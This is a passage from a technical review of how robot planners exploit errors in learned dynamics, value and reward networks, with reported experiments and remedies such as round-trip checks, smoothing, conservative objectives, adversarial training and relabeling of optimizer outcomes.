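A planner could discard bad plans if some feature of the prediction distinguished them from good ones. Tian and colleagues looked for such a feature on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration, comparing later plans that still worked with those that failed. A good detector would nearly always rank a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one, while guessing would do so half the time.

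| Detection score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 47% | 46% |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 56% | 63% |
| Size of the largest action | 61% | 50% |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 63% | 56% |

When a plan failed, the final frame predicted by the dynamics model was almost always as close to the training data as a real frame is. Unlike the mosaic that a classifier labels as a cat, this frame is an ordinary picture of the agent at its goal, and even a perfect reward network would score it highly. These plans are therefore adversarial inputs to the dynamics model but not to the reward network.

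Smoothing the score would not help much either, because the predicted and real outcomes are far apart and any useful score has to distinguish them. In a typical failure on Wall, the model predicts that the agent reaches the goal, but the agent ends on the wrong side of the wall.

### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the *round-trip check*, compares a plan with its own predicted states. They trained a small network $q$ to estimate, from two consecutive states, the action that led from one to the other. Their world models predict only one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states, so $q$ estimates the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it explained 96% of the variation in these sums, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

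For a plan with $B$ blocks, let $b_t$ be the sum of the actions in block $t$, and let $\hat s_t$ and $\hat s_{t+1}$ be the predicted states before and after it. The mismatch and the new planning cost are

$$r(a)=\frac1B\sum_t\big\|q(\hat s_t,\hat s_{t+1})-b_t\big\|^2,\qquad \tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\hat c)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}\,r(a).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the original predicted cost, and the standard deviations over the current candidates put the two terms on the same scale. On Wall, the exploited plans command larger movements than their predicted states support, so their penalty is large. The check works whenever the difference in penalty between a bad plan and a good one outweighs the advantage the model wrongly gives the bad plan, without having to identify every bad plan.

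With the check, CEM's final success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, and MPPI's rose from 0.56 to 0.94 on Wall with JEPA-WM. Planning took at most 3.1% longer. Where planners had lost few of the problems they had solved, the check brought no significant gain, and on PushT with JEPA-WM the success rate dropped from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend the check only for planners that often lose solved problems.

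Simpler remedies helped less than the check on Wall. Restricting the actions to the training range gave a success rate of 0.52, and stopping CEM at its best iteration gave 0.56. Penalizing plans on which five world models disagreed gave 0.61. If all five learned from the same faulty positions, they would have shared the error, so their disagreement could not have revealed it. Replanning helped most, at least when each search stopped after ten iterations. CEM then reached a success rate of 0.88 by its second plan, almost the same as with the check.

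None of this would correct a reward network. The round-trip check tests whether the predicted states follow from the actions and does not use the score. With exact dynamics, a plan that opens the wrong drawer would pass the check.

### Learned values as the last term of the score

Some planners look only a few steps ahead and use another network to estimate all the reward that comes later. This *value network* resembles a reward network more closely than a dynamics model does, because it assigns a number to a state. TD-MPC2, a widely used system of this kind, plans three steps ahead with MPPI and maximizes

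$$J(a)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\hat R(\hat s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H\,\hat V(\hat s_H),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. It learns the dynamics, the reward $\hat R$ and the value $\hat V$ from the robot's own experience. Researchers can check $\hat V$ on a real state by letting the robot continue from there and adding up the discounted reward it collects. The difference is a reward gap, with future reward as the true reward.

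Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, made this comparison for TD-MPC2, averaging the true reward over 100 episodes.

| Task | Action coordinates per step | Overestimation by the value network |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, run | 61 | 2,159% |

In the running task, the network's estimate was more than twenty times the reward the robot collected. Lin and colleagues made these comparisons at the start of an episode, so errors in predicted states did not contribute. But no planner had selected the measured states for their high value, so the figures do not show how much error the search added.

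Lin and colleagues trace the overestimation to a mismatch between two ways of choosing actions. During training, the planner controls the robot, but TD-MPC2 also trains a policy network to choose the actions that $\hat V$'s underlying network rates highest. $\hat V$ estimates how much reward this policy would collect. Optimizing the policy can lead it to actions that the underlying network overrates, and if the planner never takes those actions, the robot collects no data that would correct the ratings.

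*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch as a weakness of the policy. It found that TD-MPC2's policy network nearly matched the planner on a simple walking robot but fell far behind on a running dog and a running humanoid. The planner was therefore using value estimates for a policy much worse than itself. Their method, BMPC, trains the policy to imitate the planner. Lin and colleagues instead keep TD-MPC2's policy training but add a term that favours actions the planner has used. The added term greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid tasks.

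### Large value errors do not always mislead the planner

A value network can be far too optimistic and still rank plans usefully. If it adds the same amount to every candidate's value, for example, the ranking does not change. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, ran TD-MPC2 both with its planner and with the policy network alone. On the two tasks with the largest known overestimation, searching against learned rewards and values raised the average real return about seventeenfold, from 14 to 237 on the humanoid slide task and from 8 to 136 on the run task. They trained their own models, so the overestimation need not have been exactly as large as Lin and colleagues measured.

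Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why planning can tolerate value errors. Their bound on how far the planner falls short of the best possible policy has one term for errors in the dynamics, one for the planner's failure to find the maximum, and one for errors in the value. The value term is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\cdot\frac{\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest value error. They note that planning $H$ steps ahead reduces the reliance on the value by at least a factor of $\gamma^{H-1}$, compared with looking one step ahead. With $\gamma=0.99$ and three steps, this guarantees a reduction of only 2%, and the bound multiplies $\epsilon$ by about 1.3 million. The theory separates the sources of error but does not say how much each matters in practice. It also omits errors in the learned reward, because Lin and colleagues assume in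 the proof that the reward is known.

### Penalizing disagreement between value networks

Several value networks trained on the same experience tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. PL-MPC, a method from Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, uses this to make MPPI avoid doubtful values. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the networks' estimates for the last state of a plan. The planner replaces the value of that state with

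$$\hat V(\hat s_H)-\eta(u)\,u,\qquad \eta(u)=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{1+\exp\big(-(u-\mu_u)/\sigma_u\big)},$$

where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the recent mean and standard deviation of $u$, and $\eta_{\max}$ is 0.5. For example, suppose $\mu_u=6$ and $\sigma_u=4$. A plan with a value of 100 and a disagreement of 10 drops to 96.3, while one with a value of 98 and a disagreement of 2 drops only to 97.7 and now ranks higher.

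PL-MPC extends the method of Lin and colleagues with this penalty and two changes to how the value and policy networks are trained. Boyalakuntla and colleagues removed one component at a time on two humanoid tasks, balancing on an unstable board and clearing hurdles, where the full method had improved most. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Method | Balancing | Hurdles |
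|---|---|---|
| Method of Lin and colleagues | 98 ± 18 | 199 ± 13 |
| PL-MPC without the disagreement penalty | 206 ± 63 | 296 ± 21 |
| Full PL-MPC | 387 ± 255 | 466 ± 200 |

The averages favour the penalty, but the runs vary too much for three of them to establish the size of the effect. The planner also collects the training data, so the penalty changed what all the networks learned as well as which plans the planner chose. Boyalakuntla and colleagues do not regard disagreement as a calibrated estimate of error, and they say that their recorded statistics do not measure the accuracy of the values. The ablation therefore doesn't show that the planner had been choosing overrated plans or that the penalty stopped it from doing so.

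Spieler and Behnke added a different disagreement penalty to TD-MPC2 after training, and the average return on eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. Almost all of the drop came from one reaching task, where the return fell from 5,037 to 399. This may be because the penalty is 0.01 times the product of the mean and standard deviation of the value estimates. At a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the penalty is 10. If both are ten times larger, it is 1,000, as large as the value itself. On a task with high returns, the penalty could therefore outweigh everything else in the objective.

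Disagreement is somewhat informative about value errors. On the running dog, Spieler and Behnke found that episodes with more disagreement had larger value errors, with a rank correlation of 0.68 under MPPI and 0.46 under their gradient planner. But these correlations compare whole episodes, and an episode in which the dog falls over may well have both unusual states and large errors. Planning requires identifying which of several hundred candidates from the same starting state has the most inflated value, and a correlation between episodes is little evidence that disagreement can do that.

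### Underestimation and the training data

On the running dog, Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training but underestimated them by the end. They conclude that the mechanism may be more complicated than systematic overestimation.

Another experiment by Spieler and Behnke shows how the training data affect the error. They controlled the dog with BMPC's much better policy and estimated its return with value networks trained in different ways. A TD-MPC2 network trained without a planner gave every episode nearly the same value, which was far too low, presumably because its training data included no examples of the dog running well. A network trained with MPPI also underestimated the returns, but by much less. BMPC's own value network slightly overestimated them and was quite accurate for the best episodes.

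This is compatible with the overestimation that Lin and colleagues measured. They compared the value network's estimates with the return of its own, weaker policy, whereas the dog experiment tested the estimates on behaviour better than most of the training data. In both cases the network was unreliable where it had little relevant data, and whether it overestimated or underestimated depended on the behaviour it was evaluating.

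The sign of the error matters a lot to a planner. Underestimated states cannot be adversarial inputs, because they score too low. They make the planner pass over good plans, and more search against the same network will not raise those plans' scores. New data can correct overestimation once the robot follows the plan and collects less reward than predicted, but nothing draws the robot towards states that the network underestimates. Some of the poor results of planning with learned values may therefore come from missing good plans rather than from exploitation.

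### Separating the reward network's share

Tian and colleagues expect planners to exploit reward models as they exploit dynamics models, but they did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from Spieler and Behnke, whose planner follows derivatives through learned dynamics, rewards and values together. It takes five candidate plans from a policy and improves each with one gradient step. Starting from BMPC's policy, this raised the average return on the humanoid tasks from 428 to 874, compared with 769 for MPPI. On a swinging pendulum with one motor, the predicted and actual returns stayed close. More gradient steps lowered the return in some environments, and Spieler and Behnke suspect an inaccurate model was the cause. They varied the search while using all three learned networks, so the decline could equally have come from the reward or value network.

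A small change to the experiment of Tian and colleagues would separate these causes. They already execute every intermediate plan, so they could replace the distance to a goal image with a trained reward network and record the network's scores for the predicted and real outcomes, along with the true reward. Comparing these three numbers would show which of the two gaps grows as the search continues. Repeating the search with the simulator in place of the world model would show how much exploitation remains without dynamics errors.

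That last comparison matters because one kind of error can hide the other. A planner that can reach a nearly perfect score through a fault in the dynamics model can gain little more by exploiting a fault in the reward network. If engineers then improve the dynamics model, exploiting the reward network's errors may become the easiest way to get a high score, and the reward gap could grow even as the robot's predictions get better.

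A learned model may also predict an image that no camera could record, and the reward network may wrongly score it highly. The real outcome would score lower, so this mistake would appear in the dynamics gap even though the reward network contributed to it. On Wall and Cube, the final predicted frames looked ordinary, which makes this explanation unlikely there. For a world model with less realistic predictions, someone would have to check whether the highest-scoring predicted images show a completed task.

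## Tests of smoothed and adversarially trained reward networks

A standard defence against adversarial examples is to limit how fast a network's output can change with its input. A reward network limited in this way cannot have narrow false peaks, and its score must stay close to the true reward near the training data. This guarantee holds only a short distance from the data, and few experiments have tested what an optimizer does farther out.

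### What smoothness can promise

Let $x$ be the outcome of a plan and $x_0$ the nearest training example, at distance $d$. Suppose the network's error at $x_0$ is at most $\epsilon$, its Lipschitz constant is $\hat L$, and the true reward has Lipschitz constant $L$. Between $x_0$ and $x$, the score can change by at most $\hat Ld$ and the true reward by at most $Ld$, so

$$\big|\hat R(x)-R(x)\big|\ \le\ \epsilon+(\hat L+L)\,d.$$

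With $\epsilon=0.05$ and both constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.25 at a distance of 0.1 and 4.05 at a distance of 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative beyond a distance of 0.475.

Better training can extend this range to at most half the distance between the closest success and failure in the data. Suppose these have true rewards 1 and 0 and are a distance $D$ apart. Then $L$ is at least $1/D$, and because the network must score both examples to within $\epsilon$, $\hat L$ is at least $(1-2\epsilon)/D$. Even with these minimum values, the bound reaches 1 at $d=D/2$. If a drawer counts as closed within a centimetre of shut, one at 9 mm is a success and one at 11 mm is a failure. Their images are almost identical, so if a dataset contains both, the guarantee covers almost nothing. Trabucco and colleagues make a similar objection, that smoothing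 may not help when the true function is itself not smooth.

A Lipschitz constant also means little without its units. In a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.0045, about one brightness level in 255, changes the image by a distance of 1. A network with $\hat L=1$ could go from the lowest score to the highest through a change nobody would see. A much smaller constant can be enough for a task. Suppose a block covers 20 by 20 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 in each colour. Moving it elsewhere changes the image by a distance of about 24, so a network with $\hat L=0.04$ can still tell the two positions apart. To have the same effect, an unwanted change spread over the whole image would have to alter every value by about 0.11, which people would notice.

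Even a smooth reward network can give the planner a non-smooth objective, because the score depends on the actions through the dynamics. A tiny change in the gripper's path can determine whether it catches the handle.

### Three ways to smooth a network

*Spectral normalization* limits the network's slope everywhere. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, which stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of $W$. Dividing $W$ by that value makes the maximum stretch 1. If the functions between the layers don't stretch distances either, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the designer can scale the output to allow a steeper slope. The layers rarely all stretch the same direction the most, so the actual constant may be well below this limit, and the network may be too flat to distinguish success from failure.

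A *gradient penalty* adds a term such as $\alpha(\|\nabla_x\hat R(x)\|_2-1)^2$ to the training loss. This form discourages slopes both above and below 1. But it acts only at the inputs sampled during training, and a planner may search elsewhere.

*Randomized smoothing* leaves the trained network alone and averages its scores over noisy copies of the input:

$$\tilde R(x)=\mathbb E\big[\hat R(x+\eta)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2I).$$

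The slope of $\tilde R$ in a direction $u$ of length 1 is $\mathbb E[\hat R(x+\eta)\,(u\cdot\eta)]/s^2$. If $\hat R$ lies between 0 and 1, this is largest when $\hat R$ is 1 wherever $u\cdot\eta$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The Lipschitz constant of $\tilde R$ is therefore at most $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4/s$, however rough the original network is. This guarantee is weak for images, because noise of $s = 0.1$ per value is clearly visible but only guarantees a constant of at most 4, which is a hundred times the constant that was enough for the block.

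Averaging over 100 noisy copies per outcome also increases the number of score evaluations in a search from 9,000 to 900,000. Each average still has a random error with a standard deviation of up to 0.05, and picking the best of 9,000 independent averages could select an error of about 0.19. MPPI's noise smooths the score without these extra evaluations, but it does so over actions instead of images.

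None of the three methods removes broad errors. Averaging over noise leaves a constant slope unchanged, as it does in MPPI, and the other two methods allow any slope below their limit. In the earlier example of pushing a drawer shut, the learned reward $\hat R(x)=x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and no false peaks, but maximizing it still leads past the best push to one whose true reward is zero. Semantic errors can also be smooth. The reward model that Luo and colleagues tested scored wrong-drawer failures almost as high as successes, and limiting its slope would not separate them.

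Ma and colleagues measured VIP's smoothness over time, which is a different property from a small Lipschitz constant. A video is a single path through the space of images, so a steady fall in the distance to the goal along it gives almost no information about the slope in the thousands of other directions. Conversely, a network that gives every image the same score has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is useless as a reward. VIP's improvement with a larger search budget is therefore not evidence that a small Lipschitz constant protects a planner.

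### Smoothed rewards in robot learning

*REBOOT* (Hu, Rovinsky et al., 2023) used a smoothed reward to teach a four-fingered robot hand to turn objects in its palm. For each task, a user supplied 400 images of the object in the desired pose. A classifier learned to distinguish these from the robot's own camera images, and its output served as the reward for reinforcement learning. The classifier was trained with a gradient penalty of weight 10 and with *mixup*, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% goal image and 30% other image gets the label 0.7, so the classifier learns to change its score gradually between examples.

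Hu and colleagues call these two techniques essential for stable training and say the techniques also make the robot's reward more informative. After about six hours of practice, the hand turned a three-pronged object to within five degrees of the target in about 80% of attempts. However, the ablations they list vary the earlier data and the length of training, not the smoothing. They also updated the classifier after every episode, using the robot's latest images as negative examples. An image wrongly classified as a success would soon become a training example of failure, so the updates alone may have prevented exploitation.

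Chaudhary (2021), in *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies*, trained simulated robots to imitate demonstrations. The method learns a cost $c$ that separates the demonstrations from the robot's behaviour, while a policy $\pi$ learns to minimize that cost. The smoothing penalty is the largest change in cost within a small ball around each state:

$$\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\epsilon}\big|c(s,\pi(s))-c(\tilde s,\pi(\tilde s))\big|\Big].$$

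Projected gradient ascent finds the worst nearby state $\tilde s$, so each training step includes a small attack on the cost network. A similar penalty can smooth the policy. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, smoothing only the cost gave the highest average return of the combinations tried (3,715, compared with 3,562 for the demonstrations).

Smoothing the cost did not make the policy's behaviour smooth, however. The policy trained with cost smoothing alone was about seven times as sensitive to small changes in state as one trained with both penalties. Chaudhary proves that if the cost has Lipschitz constant $L_c$, the optimal value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_c/(1-\gamma L_p)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L_p$ measures how quickly the dynamics can drive nearby states apart. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_p=1$, the bound allows the value function to be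 a hundred times as steep as the cost. The theorem doesn't apply if $\gamma L_p$ is 1 or more, which may well happen when a robot makes and breaks contact.

This experiment trained the cost and policy together, so no optimizer searched against the finished cost. By contrast, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, learned rewards from ten demonstrations per simulated robot, then trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards in simulators with altered physics. On a four-legged robot with altered body masses, the average true return after a million steps was 581 (standard deviation 1,049) with an unregularized reward and 1,194 (standard deviation 1,583) with a Lipschitz penalty, compared with the expert's 3,168. Smoothing may therefore have doubled the return, but both standard deviations were larger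 than the averages.

Ovinnikov and colleagues point out that when several experts prefer different routes to the same goal, a network can learn to reward the routes. Their penalty favours features that explain every expert's behaviour equally well, and they report higher returns than with the Lipschitz penalty for all three learning algorithms they tried. This fits the idea that broad errors remain after smoothing. The comparison was slightly uneven, because they chose the strength of their own penalty from five values and that of the Lipschitz penalty from three.

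| Work | Smoothing | Did the reward stay fixed while the optimizer ran? | Comparison with an unsmoothed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gradient penalty and mixup | No | None among the listed ablations |
| Chaudhary | Penalty on the worst nearby change in cost | No | Yes |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | Lipschitz penalty | Yes, when training new policies | Yes |

All three optimized their rewards by training policies, not by planning.

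### Lowering the score where the search ends

Trabucco and colleagues do not limit the slope. Their *conservative objective models* learn to give low scores to the inputs that gradient ascent reaches. Let $\mathcal D$ be the dataset of designs $x$ with measured values $y$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of designs that 50 steps of ascent on the current network reach from the dataset. Training minimizes

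$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat R(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\hat R(x)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(\hat R(x)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

The first part lowers the scores where the ascent ends and raises them on the data. The second part is ordinary regression. If the network could set the score of each design separately, and $\mu$ stayed fixed, the minimum would be at

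$$\hat R(x)=y-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(x)}{\mathcal D(x)}-1\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the score falls by 0.3 for a design that is four times as frequent among the ascent's endpoints as in the data, and rises by 0.1 for a design where the ascent never ends. For a design outside the data, the regression term does nothing to limit the change in score. In practice, training adjusts $\alpha$ so that the average score at the ascent's endpoints exceeds the average on the data by no more than a set margin, which for continuous designs is half a standard deviation of the measured values.

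Trabucco and colleagues compared methods on seven design tasks, with 128 proposed designs per method. They measured the true value of every design and normalized the results across tasks. The best of the 128 designs scored an average of 0.985 with the conservative network and 0.750 with plain gradient ascent on an ordinary network. A robot cannot try 128 plans and keep the best, so the median design is a better guide for planning. The median score averaged 0.590 with the conservative network and 0.464 with plain ascent. The table gives median values for five of the tasks.

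| Design task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a four-legged "ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller weights for Hopper | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Short DNA sequence | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |

On the three robot tasks, plain ascent produced designs far worse than the best known one. Conservative training prevented much of that shortfall, but its typical design was at most about as good as the best one in the data. On the superconductor and DNA sequence tasks, plain ascent found real improvements on the best design in the data. Conservative training lost all of that improvement on the superconductor and about two thirds of it on the DNA sequence.

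Trabucco and colleagues also varied the strength of the search, which the experiments with smoothed rewards did not do systematically. They recorded the true value of the designs after each ascent step. With an ordinary network, designs improved at first but soon got worse, while with the conservative network they stayed good. The adversarial view predicts this decline, and training against the optimizer's own endpoints largely removed it.

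The protection depends on using the same search in training and afterwards. The final ascent takes 50 steps because the training ascent did, so it stays where training has lowered the scores. A planner that started CEM from a wide distribution could reach overrated inputs that the training ascent never visited. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with a large enough $\alpha$, the average score at the endpoints does not exceed the average true value. Individual designs can still be overrated, and a planner could choose one of them because it picks the highest score.

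Protecting a robot's reward network with this loss would require running the training search over action sequences, because ascent on pixels mostly finds images that no arm can produce. The loss would also lower scores whether or not they were wrong. If the search ended at both the middle drawer and the upper one, training would lower the scores for both, since identifying the right drawer would require new labels.

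### Adversarial training of a dynamics model

The closest test with a planner concerns a dynamics model. Agrawal and colleagues started from a model $f$ that predicts the features $z'$ of the next image from the current features $z$ and an action $a$. They then trained it further on the worst small changes to both inputs:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty\le\epsilon_z,\ \|\delta_a\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\big\|f(z+\delta_z,\,a+\delta_a)-z'\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

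The method, *adversarial world modeling*, approximates the inner maximum in one step. It starts from a random change within the limits, moves each coordinate by 1.25 times its limit in the direction that increases the error, and clips the result back to the limits. The limits are fixed fractions of the standard deviation of the features and actions. Two or three steps gave no consistent improvement over one.

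The target $z'$ stays the same when the inputs change, although a different action would lead to a slightly different image. The training therefore makes the model less sensitive to small changes without adding information about the world. This works only while the changes are small enough that the correct target would barely differ. On Wall, large changes to the image features reduced success, and Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they distort what the features mean.

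They tested the result on 50 trajectories per task, replanning after every action. The first four rows of the table are success rates in percent, and the last two are scores out of 100 for how well the final shape matches the goal.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, adversarially trained model | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 98 | 92 |
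| Wall | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 18 | 39 | 39 |
| Granular material | 74 | 79 | 80 |

With adversarial training, the gradient planner improved on every task and roughly matched CEM in less than a tenth of the computing time. The training also made the planning cost smoother and narrowed the dynamics gap. This supports the view that a gradient planner exploits roughness in a network and that small adversarial changes during training can reduce the problem.

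Agrawal and colleagues also ran the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and trained the model on the outcomes, which helped less than adversarial training. Success rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall. They conclude that coverage of the visited states was not the main problem. On PushT, however, this training used 6,000 trajectories and the adversarial training used 20,000, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference there.

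The Wall result also calls for caution because Agrawal and colleagues used the released data in which Tian and colleagues found inconsistent position labels. Adversarial training cannot correct those labels, and replanning hides much of their effect, so a 96% success rate with replanning does not show that the model's broad error is gone.

The same training might affect a reward network differently from a dynamics model. Dynamics errors compound over a plan, so small gains in stability at each step can add up, but a reward network's errors do not compound this way when the dynamics are exact. A smoother score would also make it easier for a gradient planner to find the highest-scoring plan, which helps only if that plan actually succeeds at the task.

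### MPPI against ordinary reward networks

No published experiment appears to have run CEM, MPPI or a gradient planner against a smoothed or adversarially trained reward network, compared the result with an ordinary network, and measured the true reward. Bakshi and Bose (2026) come closest in *Goodhart in the Planner*, where they measured the effect of planning with MPPI against ordinary reward networks and tested remedies other than smoothing and adversarial training. Their main experiments planned with the exact simulator, so errors in a learned dynamics model did not cause the loss of up to 76% of the true return that Khattar and colleagues cite.

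Bakshi and Bose trained their reward networks on pairs of short recordings in which a person or a program had marked the better one. MPPI sampled 256 plans of 20 steps around a policy that imitated the recorded behaviour. They made MPPI optimize more aggressively by lowering the temperature $\lambda$, with 3 as a gentle setting and 0.01 as an aggressive one. They also ran MPPI with the true reward as a control.

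| Task | Reward used by the planner | True return, gentler search | True return, harder search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | True reward | 884 | 980 |
| HalfCheetah | Learned from 2,000 human comparisons | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper | True reward | 575 | 396 |
| Hopper | Learned from 2,000 human comparisons | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer | Learned from 500 synthetic comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | Learned from 2,000 synthetic comparisons | 899 | 948 |
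| Sliding a plate | Learned from 500 synthetic comparisons | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate | Learned from 2,000 synthetic comparisons | 977 | 319 |

On HalfCheetah, harder search raised the return with the true reward and lowered it with the learned one, which is strong evidence that the search selected the network's errors. The Hopper result is less clear because the return fell even with the true reward. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead and often made the robot fall later. Four times as many comparisons made harder search safe for the drawer but not for the plate. With 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, while every search at a temperature of 0.1 or below left it shut in all 20. The networks still agreed with 75% to 97% of the held-out comparisons.

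These results do not show whether the errors were narrow or broad, so it is unclear whether smoothing would have prevented the failures.

Bakshi and Bose list several remedies, none of which involves smoothing the network. Ensembles, automatic temperatures and different sample weights each helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Collecting labels for the planner's own trajectories helped most. Bakshi and Bose also derived a rule for how hard a planner can safely search, based on how much the network's error varies among the candidate plans.

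Let $w_i$ be the weight of candidate $i$, scaled so that equal weights are all 1, and let $s$ be the root mean square of $w_i-1$. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across the candidates, the gain in score that the search reports can differ from the true gain by at most

$$\sigma_e\,s.$$

Putting all the weight on one plan out of 256 gives $s\approx16$, so the worst-case error is $16\sigma_e$, compared with about $2.8\sigma_e$ if the errors are independent and normal. When only $\sigma_e$ is known, a planner can guarantee a positive gain only if $\sigma_e$ is smaller than the standard deviation of the scores. The best weights in that case grow linearly with the score above a threshold, whereas standard MPPI weights grow exponentially.

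Under this condition, a limit on the slope is not enough to guarantee that searching will help. Suppose the candidates' outcomes lie within a distance $D$ of each other. Their scores then have a standard deviation of at most $\hat LD/2$. The error can change at a rate of up to $\hat L+L$, so smoothness guarantees only that its standard deviation is at most $(\hat L+L)D/2$, which is never below the standard deviation of the scores. The planner also needs evidence that higher scores go with higher true reward among the candidates.

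Bakshi and Bose obtained such evidence by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by true return, and they suggest that a person could do the ranking for a deployed robot. The resulting rule was the safest remedy they tested. With it, the robot earned 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, so it would still have done better there without searching. The rule also cannot detect an error that the network shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

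## Tests of retraining the reward on what the optimizer finds

When an optimizer finds outcomes that the reward network overrates, those outcomes can be used as training data to correct the network. Of the remedies Bakshi and Bose tried, labeling the planner's own trajectories helped most, and other groups have built training methods around this idea. Some of these methods have a person judge the outcomes, while others automatically label every outcome a failure, which saves effort but mislabels real successes.

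### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm using a success classifier's log-probability, $\log p(\text{success}\mid s)$ for an image $s$, as the reward. They warn that a learner can exploit such a classifier by reaching images unlike those in its training set, because the classifier wrongly accepts some of them. They think preventing this would require a set of failure examples that covers the whole state space. In *SERL*, which describes a software package for training real robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the same warning and call the states that fool the classifier "adversarial". The robot actually reaches these states, so the error is entirely reward gap.

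Neither paper measures how often this happens, and a simple classifier can work well. Luo, Hu and colleagues used one to train a robot to route a cable into a clip and to move an object between bins, and the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Learning started from 20 demonstrations and took 30 to 60 minutes per policy, so the images the robot produced may have stayed close to the classifier's training images.

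In the first remedy of Singh and colleagues, the robot regularly asks a person whether the highest-scoring state since the last question is a success, and the classifier trains on the answer. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain worked less well. Singh and colleagues explain that the learner is trained to reach high-scoring states, so the harmful errors are false successes, which occur only among those states.

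In the real-robot experiments, the user supplied 80 images of success per task and answered 25 to 75 questions, fewer than one per 200 steps of practice. The second remedy in the table, VICE, labels every visited state as a failure. Each percentage is a success rate over ten trials.

| Task | Classifier without either remedy | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
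| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The robot could have scored the zeros in the first column without exploiting the classifier. In simulated tests of opening a door and picking up a ball, training with a reward based on the simulator's true record of success also failed in most runs, presumably because that reward gave no guidance until the robot succeeded. A classifier that never mistakes a failure for a success can fail in the same way. Comparing the classifier's scores at the end of training with the true outcomes would show which failure occurred, but Singh and colleagues report only success rates. The questions may also have helped in two ways, since a "no" removes a false success and a "yes" adds a new example of a real one.

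Singh and colleagues also compared training with and without mixup, the blending of images and labels that REBOOT used for smoothing. Mixup greatly improved performance on the simulated door and ball tasks but slightly reduced it on pushing a mug.

### VICE and the cost of calling every visited state a failure

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE because a learner can exploit a success classifier, and nobody knows in advance which failures to include in the classifier's training data. The user provides only examples of success. VICE adds every state the robot visits to the training data as a failure, retrains the classifier to separate these states from the examples, and then trains the robot against the updated classifier. If a state fools the classifier, its score falls after the robot visits it. Conservative objective models similarly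 lower the scores of designs where the search ends.

Some of the visited states may be real successes, however, and their scores fall too. A standard result about classifiers shows by how much. Let $p_E(s)$ be the frequency of state $s$ among the examples and $p_\pi(s)$ its frequency among the visited states. If training uses equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier gives

$$D^*(s)=\frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s)+p_\pi(s)}.$$

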